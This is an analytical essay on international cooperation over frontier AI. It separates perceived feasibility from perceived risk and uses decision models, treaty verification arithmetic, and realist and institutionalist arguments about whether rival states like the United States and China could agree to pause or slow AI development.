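# Perceived feasibility of international AI cooperation as a dimension separate from perceived risk

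## What does it mean to say that international AI cooperation is feasible?

International AI cooperation covers any agreement between states about how they build or use artificial intelligence, from a telephone line between officials to a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems. People's views of it depend on how dangerous they think advanced AI would be without limits and on whether they think states could make limits work. Public debate tends to conflate these two beliefs. Of two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five, one might want the United States and China to sign a treaty that stops the most advanced development. The other might want a national project, in which the American government leads or backs an effort to build the most advanced AI before any rival does. They may disagree because only the first believes a treaty would hold.

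*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and collects estimates of the danger from AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Proposed remedies range from strict licensing to a joint global project, and from racing ahead while slowing opponents to outright prohibition. Elon Musk, who founded the company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. His reason depends on a belief about whether others would hold back, which would make as much sense if the risk were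 5% as if it were 50%.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence, which many AI companies openly aim to build, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI systems. It matters for treaties because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that come from only a few suppliers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

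The United States and China hold most of this compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by around seven months. A limit on frontier AI would mean little unless both countries took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

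### Feasible, believed feasible, desirable

Perceived risk is how likely and how severe a person thinks harm from advanced AI would be without a given limit. Perceived feasibility is how likely a person thinks it is that states could agree on, verify and enforce that limit if they seriously tried.

Perceived feasibility is a person's belief about what is feasible, and it can be wrong. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible relative to the knowledge of the time. In the early twentieth century, space flight was infeasible relative to what anyone knew, although the laws of physics permitted it. Beliefs about the feasibility of AI treaties can be wrong for the same reason, because nobody yet knows how well inspectors could monitor chips. They can also be wrong because a person doesn't know what specialists already know.

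Wanting an agreement does not make it feasible. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, call the idea that desirability implies feasibility "patently false", but the mistake is common. Jewell and Cherp (2019), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, criticize work on climate policy for focusing on benefits and motivations when it should ask what an action costs and who has the capacity to bear that cost. In AI law, *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes desirability from feasibility, arguing that international governance may be desirable but that it is less clear that treaties could or should regulate something so widespread. A person can also think a halt to frontier development is achievable but oppose it because it would mean forgoing medicines and growth.

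### What "if they tried" adds

The conditional clause in the definition comes from Brennan and Southwood, who define feasibility as a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". They reject bare possibility as the standard because a person with no medical training could complete a brain operation by a fluke, and nobody would call that feasible. They also reject plain likelihood, because a very lazy father may be almost certain to stay in bed and miss his daughter's hockey game even though nothing prevents him from going.

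Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, propose two tests of feasibility. Under the categorical test, an outcome is infeasible if it violates a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable, given that the agents try, in the face of soft constraints. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, lower the odds of success, but people can sometimes change them. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would break no law of nature, so the argument about AI agreements is almost entirely about soft constraints, and sensible answers to it are matters of degree.

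*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) restates the theory and makes clear that other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint, but one's own does not. For an American president acting alone, China's reluctance is as real an obstacle as a shortage of inspectors, but for the two governments considered as a single agent, the same reluctance is just a failure to try. Brennan and Southwood warn that "we" can shift from one group to another in the middle of an argument, which could easily happen with "we can't cooperate on AI." The definition of perceived feasibility treats the states together as the agent. On that reading, Scher and colleagues can consistently hold that their treaty would be technically sufficient today and that the political will for it does not exist.

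One objection is that this account ignores too much, including whatever keeps a government from ever trying, such as an industry lobby or an election. Hamlin reports that the philosopher David Wiens has criticised how the theory handles motivation. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) offers a possible solution by accepting that claims about feasibility serve several purposes, including prediction, comparison and the allocation of blame. A forecaster needs both the chance that governments try and the chance that they succeed if they do. If someone estimates these at 10% and 60%, the forecast for a working treaty is 6%. A campaigner deciding whether to push for that treaty needs the 60%, because the campaign is itself an attempt to make governments try.

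### Agreeing, verifying, enforcing

If states make a serious attempt to cooperate, success requires agreement, verification and enforcement. States must agree on terms, each must be able to check that the others comply, and any breach must lead to penalties or countermeasures strong enough to matter. Perceived feasibility is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

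Willing governments can still fail to agree. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that so few parties can develop advanced AI that a deal among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to contain the main risks, which in theory should make agreement easier than in a field like health. But the three favour different kinds of rules, and with no government above them, they are unsure of one another's intentions and of whether anyone would enforce a deal. Enforcement can fail even when a violation is detected. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and openly tested a bomb in 2006, and its programme continued despite United Nations sanctions. Finke describes a wide range of enforcement proposals for AI. Some would rely on reputation and sanctions, as most treaties do, while others would give each party a key to the others'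 AI infrastructure, so that any party could stop development by withholding its key.

Suppose two sceptics, Maria and Jonas, are considering the same halt between the United States and China. Maria gives agreement an even chance and expects good verification, but doubts that anyone would punish a cheat, so her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. Jonas doubts that the two governments would agree on terms but is confident about the rest, so his is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20.

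| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| States agree | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| They can verify, given agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| They can enforce, given both | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Perceived feasibility | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, if enforcement became certain | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| The same, if agreement became certain | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Maria and Jonas would give the same answer in a survey that asked only for their overall estimates. But a reliable system of shared keys would double Maria's estimate and barely change Jonas's, while a signed text would quadruple his.

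The arithmetic changes one component while holding the others fixed, but in practice they change together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, either of which could attempt a breakout by breaking the agreement to seek a decisive lead. In the model, cooperation is sustainable only while the monitoring that deters a breakout costs no more than either side gains from the deal. In Gan's worked example, that condition holds for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the condition fails from the start. These figures are illustrative and rest on assumed national payoffs, but it is plausible that states have more reason to sign when they expect inspection to be cheap and reliable. Better inspection technology might therefore sway Jonas after all, by changing his first number.

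### Which agreement, among whom, and when

Maria and Jonas have the same agreement in mind, but in most arguments about "cooperation" we can't assume that both sides do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, from panels that build scientific consensus to organisations that enforce restrictions. Jewell and Cherp, drawing on Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, ask three questions about any climate target: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom. These questions also apply to AI with little change.

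Some possible agreements are more demanding than others. A hotline between officials in Washington and Beijing is among the least demanding. It is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary and non-binding step that reduces secrecy or misunderstanding. Either side can check that the line works by calling, and there is little to enforce because neither gives up anything the other could exploit. Sharing reports of AI accidents is somewhat more demanding, because a government can read what its rival discloses but cannot easily tell what the rival left out.

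Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, is a much bigger step up, because a party that cheats may now gain a real advantage. One way to do it is to cap the compute used in any single training run. Finke notes that even with a cap below today's common level, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms. A halt, which stops development beyond a set level of capability or compute, has to prevent those improvements too. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. It also restricts research on algorithms and requires any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Their illustration of how states might get there starts with joint declarations and communication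 channels, and reaches the halt only after the two governments have tested their means of verification. Someone can therefore consistently give the hotline a 95% chance and the halt a 5% chance.

How feasible an agreement seems depends partly on how many countries join. An agreement among fewer countries is easier to negotiate, but it leaves more of the world outside the limit. The same person may therefore think a two-country halt is workable for two years but hopeless for twenty.

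Feasibility also changes over time. Silva's example is a person who cannot speak Portuguese now but could after studying it. For AI cooperation, the event that people most often imagine making it feasible is a serious accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a future in which the international community shuts down a dangerous AI system, sees the episode as a "warning shot", and countries then agree to restrict new training runs. Fear did have some such effect in the nuclear case. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or worse, and argues that beliefs this strong led states to accept international inspections they would otherwise have found burdensome or intrusive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contends that the room for AI cooperation is already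 widening as governments and publics come to see uncontrolled AI as more damaging. Much of its evidence consists of expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, none of which obliges a state to give anything up. Still, perceived risk can affect perceived feasibility, even though the two are separate beliefs, because anyone who expects governments to become frightened has a reason to expect them to concede more.

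Waiting for the accident could make an agreement harder to verify, though. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to find would be 81 times smaller. A shock in 2030 could therefore make agreement much more likely than it is now but verification much harder, and the overall chance of a verifiable agreement could rise or fall depending on which change is larger.

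Someone who says that international AI cooperation is impossible may mean that Washington and Beijing will never try, that they would deadlock over the terms of a halt, that inspectors would miss hidden chips, or that nobody would dare punish a superpower. Better chip monitoring would address the worry about inspectors but do little about the fear of confronting a superpower. Neither worry is much of an argument against installing a hotline.

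## Why can two people who fear AI equally want opposite policies?

Someone choosing between a race and an agreement has to consider how dangerous the race is, how likely the agreement is to work, and what happens if it fails. A small decision model, with numbers assumed for illustration, shows how these considerations combine.

Imagine an adviser to one of two rival governments. The adviser can recommend racing to build superintelligence first, or holding back and seeking a halt. On the adviser's scale, a victory for their own country with the AI under control counts as 1 and a catastrophe counts as 0. Six quantities matter:

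- r is the chance of catastrophe in a race.
- s is the chance of catastrophe under a working agreement.
- w is the chance of winning the race, if no catastrophe occurs.
- d is the value of a rival's victory.
- a is the value of the shared outcome under a working agreement.
- q is perceived feasibility, the chance that the agreement works.

A race avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − r. The adviser's country then either wins, which is worth 1, or loses, which is worth d:

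Value of racing = (1 − r)(w + (1 − w)d)

An attempt at agreement works with probability q. If it fails, the rival has raced on in the meantime and wins, unless its race ends in catastrophe:

Value of seeking an agreement = q(1 − s)a + (1 − q)(1 − r)d

Setting the two values equal and solving for q gives the threshold:

q* = (1 − r)w(1 − d) / [(1 − s)a − (1 − r)d]

The numerator is what the adviser loses by trying for an agreement and failing, compared with racing from the start. The denominator is the difference in value between a successful attempt and a failed one. An adviser should seek the agreement if their q is above the threshold and race if it is below.

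Suppose s = 0.05, w = 0.7, d = 0.3 and a = 0.8. The shared outcome is worth less than victory because a halt has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues advocate a halt but concede that it would mean forgoing beneficial AI and would open some paths to authoritarian power.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race (r) | Value of racing | Value if the agreement works | Value if it fails | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
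| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Two advisers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 and differ only in q. For the adviser with q = 0.75, seeking an agreement is worth 0.62 and racing 0.55. For the one with q = 0.4, seeking an agreement is worth only 0.43, so that adviser recommends racing. They recommend opposite policies even though they are equally afraid of AI and equally attached to their country.

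### Feasibility matters most at middling risk

At r = 0.1, an adviser needs to be 90% confident in the agreement before giving up the race, and few people are that confident about any treaty between great powers. At r = 0.9, a 7% chance is enough, because racing is then worth so little that a failed attempt loses almost nothing by comparison. Near either extreme, people with quite different views of diplomacy favor the same policy.

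Suppose people's estimates of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two people picked at random who both believe r = 0.1 would choose different policies 18% of the time. The figure is 47% at r = 0.3, 42% at r = 0.6 and 13% at r = 0.9. Disagreement is most common when r is about 0.4. An argument about verification or Chinese intentions is therefore most likely to change the policy someone prefers if they think catastrophe is a serious possibility but far from certain.

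Maria and Jonas, the sceptics who put the feasibility of a halt at 0.20, would race at both r = 0.3 and r = 0.6. At that feasibility, they would support the halt only if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 72%. Someone trying to persuade them could argue that the danger is that high, or could address their doubts about enforcement and about agreeing terms. At r = 0.6, raising their estimate of feasibility, q, from 0.20 to 0.35 would be enough.

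### The value placed on a rival's victory

A third quantity, d, is easy to mistake for a belief about risk or feasibility. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or a decisive Chinese military advantage. In the example, the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the 10% risk and builds.

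That choice depends on setting d to zero. Suppose instead that a Chinese victory is worth 0.6, that a Chinese project carries the same 10% risk, and that a world without superintelligence is worth as much as a safe American one. Holding back then scores 0.91 and building scores 0.90. Katzke and Futerman also quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which amounts to setting d well above zero.

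In the decision model, suppose two advisers agree about the danger of AI (r = 0.6) and the prospects for a treaty (q = 0.3), but one thinks a rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe (d = 0) and the other gives it a value of 0.6. The first prefers racing, worth 0.28, to seeking an agreement, worth 0.23. The second prefers seeking an agreement, worth 0.40, to racing, worth 0.35. An observer who knew only that they agreed about the danger would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first had less faith in treaties, and one who knew only that they agreed about treaties would probably conclude, also wrongly, that the first was less afraid of AI.

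The effect of d is not always large or in the expected direction. At r = 0.3, raising d from 0 to 0.6 lowers the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.58. Someone who dreads a rival's victory has a reason to race, but also a reason to avoid a race with a 30% chance of defeat, and the two nearly cancel. At r = 0.1, raising d makes an agreement less attractive, because a person who thinks AI is fairly safe and doesn't much mind who wins gains little from a treaty. Some people consider a rival's victory far worse than catastrophe, which makes d a large negative number. For them the threshold approaches w, here 0.7, whatever the value of r. They should seek an agreement only if it is more likely to work than their country is to win, and even great fear of AI would barely change that.

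The choice of policy also depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with the other outcomes. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. On a scale from catastrophe at 0 to victory at 1, that puts a rival's victory at 0.8 and nobody building superintelligence at 0.9. With these values, the threshold at r = 0.3 falls from 0.62 to 0.33, so the adviser with q = 0.4 changes sides without revising any probability. At r = 0.1, however, the threshold stays high, at 0.93, because an agreement with a 5% residual risk only halves the danger.

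Little evidence constrains these values. Gan builds a similar set of national payoffs by giving survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a further 4, and says that no evidence guides either figure. Before costs, a rival's victory is then worth 0.2 times as much as one's own, and an equal share of control is worth 0.6 times as much.

In debate, people often present a judgement about d as a judgement about risk. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* observes that those who call a Chinese victory worse are usually worried about a less valuable future rather than a greater chance of AI takeover, and that people switch between the two a fair amount. The word "danger" makes these concerns easy to confuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war that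 might turn nuclear, and losing control of the AI. In the decision model, war and loss of control belong in r, while defeat depends on w and d. Someone who calls the race dangerous because their country might lose may well be arguing for going faster.

Sometimes the same facts about a rival affect both d and r. The forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* predicts that people would live fairly well under the Chinese Communist Party, but that most of the future's potential value would be lost. It also predicts that a Chinese lead would make AI takeover more likely, because fewer people in China work on the problem and the lead would probably be narrow. Another forum essay, *China won’t win the AI race*, suggests that the party might be quicker to shut down an AI that threatened it because it is so intent on keeping power. A reader could accept that argument and still think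 a Chinese victory would be terrible. Neither essay settles how the Chinese government would behave, but they show why people asked "how bad would it be if China won?" in a survey may be answering two different questions.

Winning the AI race may also harm the winning country. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would endanger the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Anyone who accepts this should see less difference between winning and losing, and so less to gain from racing.

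In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that cooperation is a workable alternative. A reader who accepts the first two claims but rejects the third might still favour a race.

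### Separate, but not independent

Perceived risk (r) and perceived feasibility (q) depend on different evidence. Experiments on whether developers can control AI systems bear on r, but they don't show whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. The history of arms treaties bears on q, but not on whether superintelligence would obey its makers. Each belief can also change a person's choice independently. A racer with r at 0.3 and q at 0.4 becomes a supporter of the agreement if q alone rises to 0.75 or r alone rises to 0.6.

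Perceived risk and perceived feasibility are not independent, because frightened governments may concede more. If only the adviser is afraid, the threshold that q must exceed falls but q stays the same. Fear shared by leaders on both sides can also raise q. For an adviser with q = 0.25, increasing the estimate of r from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the threshold to 0.31, which is still above q. But if the adviser sees that leaders on both sides share the fear and raises q to 0.35 as a result, the agreement becomes the better choice.

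Several models of the race support this link. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers whether a state would cheat on a rival that was holding back. If p is the chance of doom, W the gain from winning and D the loss from doom, cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. Restraint can therefore hold once p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. The value of a rival's victory doesn't affect the result, because a rival that holds back cannot win. One commenter objected that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold. The essay covers only incentives, not politics or personalities, so a p above the threshold removes one obstacle to an agreement but doesn't show that states could reach one.

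In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whether states race or pause depends on how the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence compares with the benefit of winning. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe in its model. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that each will race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times the benefit, each will pause even if the other races. Between those thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, where each will pause only if it expects the other to. The calculation uses the same level of harm for both states, and the paper leaves for later work what happens when their beliefs about it differ.

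Whether both sides know of the danger also matters in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, though states may still race. They conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until states build ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows of the danger and knows that the other knows. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

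Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy its AI. If either side's AI escapes control, both suffer, so the harm from a catastrophe lowers the payoffs from waiting and from going first equally and does not affect the choice between them. Greater danger therefore does not slow the race, and Tan argues that even a serious accident would not, since the winner would still take everything.

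The decision model reproduces this cancellation when q is zero. Racing is then worth (1 − r)(w + (1 − w)d) and holding back is worth (1 − r)d. Both contain the factor 1 − r, so racing is better at any risk short of certain catastrophe if the country has some chance of winning and prefers its own victory. Tan's result is therefore consistent with the finding that shared fear helps. Fear gives a state a reason to hold back only if it sees some chance that its rival will too. If leaders become frightened after they have stopped expecting each other to cooperate, the fear may come too late to produce an agreement.

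A single belief about the technology can also affect both dimensions. Katzke and Futerman point out that people who want to race to superintelligence usually assume it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of the system would be disastrous, so r goes up. But a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate when a state would stay in an agreement that monitors AI chips. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of disaster, a state stays in as long as cheating gives it less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating and the risk of disaster is the same, the limit falls to 56%.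 A person who comes to believe in a decisive advantage may therefore become more afraid of the race and less hopeful about stopping it.

### What the model leaves out

The most important simplification is that the adviser must choose between talking and racing. Governments can do both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated arms limits while building weapons. Suppose a country that tries and fails to reach an agreement can return to the race with a 0.5 chance of winning, down from 0.7, instead of no chance. At r = 0.3, the threshold then falls from 0.62 to 0.32, and the adviser with q = 0.4 should seek the agreement after all. If talks didn't slow the country's progress at all, any chance of success would justify them. Much of the disagreement between the two original advisers might therefore depend on how far trying for an agreement sets a country back, which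 is separate from both risk and feasibility.

The model also defines q on the assumption that both governments try, but an adviser to one government cannot be sure that the other will. If q is 0.75 and there is a 60% chance that the rival will make a serious effort, the chance that matters for the decision is 0.45, which is below the threshold at r = 0.3.

A rival without a competitor might also go more slowly and take more care. In Gan's illustrative figures, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries advance and 20% if only one does. Such a difference can prevent the cancellation Tan describes. If r were 0.9 in a two-way race and 0.5 when only the rival raced, holding back would be worth 0.15 and racing 0.08, even to someone certain that talks would fail.

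The model also leaves out partial agreements. Suppose that a pact to slow AI down would leave a 15% chance of catastrophe and be worth 0.85 if catastrophe were avoided. An adviser with r = 0.3 who gives a halt a 40% chance of success might give this pact an 80% chance. Seeking the pact would then be worth 0.62, compared with 0.55 for racing, so the adviser would support a treaty to slow AI down while opposing one to halt it.

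## Why do realists and institutionalists disagree about cooperation between rivals?

An adviser who puts the chance of a working agreement at 0.4 or 0.75 relies on a view of how rival states behave. Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly in relation to trade and nuclear weapons. Realists expect rivalry and distrust to keep cooperation between great powers rare and shallow. Institutionalists hold that agreements and organisations can make cooperation between self-interested states last.

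Realists and institutionalists share most of their premises. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, builds realism on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state can do others some military harm, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. Mearsheimer infers that states will fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power at their rivals' expense. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, a founding work of institutionalism, accepts the premise that states are rational egoists but argues that realist pessimism about cooperation doesn't follow from it.

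Both schools accept that rivals cooperate. Mearsheimer points out that Germany and the Soviet Union joined forces against Poland in 1939, and that the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. By Keohane's definition, cooperation happens only where policies actually or potentially conflict, since governments whose policies already suit each other have nothing to negotiate. The schools disagree about how much rivals can persuade one another to give up, and for how long.

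### Cheating and the shadow of the future

Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit AI, and each can comply or cheat. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with the row state's first.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Cheat | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, a state does better by cheating, no matter what its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival complies, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 2, although both would have gotten 4 by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each confess to save themselves and end up with longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

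Keohane answers that governments rarely deal with each other only once. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that tit for tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, does well in many repeated versions of the game. A government that expects to deal with its rival for years has to weigh a short-term gain from cheating against a long period of retaliation. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future. Axelrod and Keohane developed the argument in a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*.

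How long the cheating goes unseen matters a great deal. Let δ be the weight a government places on the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the government is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. A cheat who escapes notice for k rounds collects 5 in each of them. The rival then abandons the agreement for good, and both get 2 from then on. Averaged over time with these weights, cheating is worth 5(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k, and complying is worth 4. Complying is at least as good when

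δ^k ≥ 1/3

If the rival notices cheating after one round, cooperation holds when δ is at least 0.33. The minimum rises to 0.69 if noticing takes three rounds, and to 0.91 if it takes twelve. Governments with a δ of 0.9 can sustain an agreement despite a delay of ten rounds.

If each round lasts a month, a government with a δ of 0.9 is very impatient, giving a payoff a year away only 28% of the weight of one today. With these numbers, even that government would be deterred if inspectors could find hidden AI training within ten months. Whether they could work that fast is a technical question, and the threshold also depends on the payoffs. Keohane's illustration uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which raises the right-hand side from 1/3 to 1/2. If undetected cheating were worth 14 a round instead of 5, the right-hand side would rise to 0.83, and deterrence would require a δ of 0.94 even if cheating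 were detected after only three rounds.

Institutions can help in several ways, which Mearsheimer summarises fairly before criticising them. Regular meetings give states more future dealings to lose, which raises δ. Monitoring shortens k. Linking issues makes punishment more severe. If a state that cheated on AI also lost trade worth 1 a round, the right-hand side would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. Keohane gives an extreme case in which both prisoners belong to the Mafia. Each expects the organisation to kill anyone who confesses, so keeping quiet is the better choice even in a single round.

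### A breakout that ends the game

All of this assumes that the victim of cheating survives to retaliate, and Mearsheimer objects that in military affairs it may not. A country that catches its partner cheating on tariffs can raise its own the next year, but one that finds its partner has secretly built a war-winning weapon may not last long enough to respond. Mearsheimer takes this point from Charles Lipson, whose work belongs to the institutionalist literature and who warned in 1984 of the special danger of a sudden, decisive betrayal.

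The repeated game can account for this objection. Let w be the chance that a breakout succeeds before the rival notices, in which case the winner keeps collecting 5 every round and is never punished. The condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/[3(1 − w)].

| Rounds before detection | Lowest δ if w = 0 | Lowest δ if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

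Once w exceeds two-thirds, no amount of patience sustains the agreement. If outright victory is worth 10 a round instead of 5, that limit falls to one-quarter. The table also makes slow inspection look better than it is, because it holds w fixed. In practice, a cheat is more likely to finish in twelve rounds than in three.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) reply to Mearsheimer and reject the suggestion that their theory covers only trade and the environment. Realists advise states to plan for the worst because states cannot know what their rivals are doing. Keohane and Martin answer that this uncertainty makes information especially valuable in security, because a government that can see its rival's preparations does not have to assume the worst about them.

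This is a good reply if the warning arrives in time. Even if inspectors could reliably detect a secret superintelligence within a week of its completion, the victim might already be unable to respond. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a sudden and decisive advantage should therefore give Mearsheimer's objection great weight. But if the advantage is expected to build up over a year or two, through visible purchases of chips and electricity, an AI agreement can be treated much more like a trade agreement. People who differ on this point could agree about everything else in international relations and still rate the feasibility of cooperation very differently.

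### Who gains more?

Realists also object that states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain from an agreement compared with what a rival gains, and even perfect inspection would not resolve this objection. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misunderstood how the lack of a world government affects states' willingness to cooperate. In passages that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco holds that states aim above all to stop others from gaining on them. On this view, a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that favours its partners, even if it would make large absolute gains.

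Suppose a state values an outcome at its own payoff minus a fraction α of its rival's. Without an agreement, each side gets 2. With one, the state would get 4 and its rival 6. The agreement would double the state's own payoff, but it will sign only if α is below one-half, because above that, α times the rival's gain of 4 is more than the state's own gain of 2.

Concern for relative gains also makes an evenly balanced agreement harder to enforce, because harming the rival becomes part of the reward for cheating. With the original payoffs and no chance of a decisive breakout, δ^k must be at least 1/3 when α is 0 and at least 3/4 when α is 1/2. When α is 1, each side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no agreement can last.

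Keohane and Martin rely on an answer that the political scientist Duncan Snidal published in 1991. By their summary, he argues that relative gains are unlikely to matter much if the absolute gains are substantial or if more than two states are involved. Suppose two states sign an agreement and each gains 2. If no other states exist, neither has moved ahead of the other. If ten other states of similar weight are outside the agreement, both members have moved ahead of all ten, so each has a reason to sign even if it cares only about its relative position.

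AI is close to Snidal's difficult case because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so each compares itself mainly with the other. Each could even believe that the same halt favours its rival. Chinese officials might think it freezes them several months behind, while American officials might think it stops them from extending that lead. The other part of Snidal's answer is more encouraging, because if both governments think a race could destroy them, the absolute gain from stopping it is enormous.

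Mearsheimer cites three studies in which relative gains mattered even among allies. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over global communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Grieco found something similar in American and European talks on trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno found the same concern in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These findings suggest that relative gains matter in economic deals too. They don't show that this concern makes cooperation impossible, nor does Mearsheimer claim that it does, and the countries involved went on to strengthen the world trading system.

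Keohane and Martin accept that the division of gains matters and ask when it matters most. Both they and Mearsheimer mention the balance between attack and defence. Where an aggressor would suffer very heavy losses, a small lead is hard to convert into conquest. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence would still work after superintelligence arrives therefore has less reason to fear a rival's relative gain. Keohane and Martin add that institutions can reassure states by publishing figures that show the gains are staying even. Regular disclosure of each side's compute might do this for AI, although it would also alarm whichever side saw itself falling behind.

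### Do institutions change anything?

Mearsheimer's broadest claim is that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. Strong states design them to keep or increase their power. NATO, the American-led military alliance, helped to prevent a third world war, but Mearsheimer credits the balance of power between the two superpowers with keeping the peace and sees NATO as an American tool for managing that balance. If he is right, an international AI agency would do only what Washington and Beijing already wanted, and a clever design would be no reason to consider cooperation more feasible.

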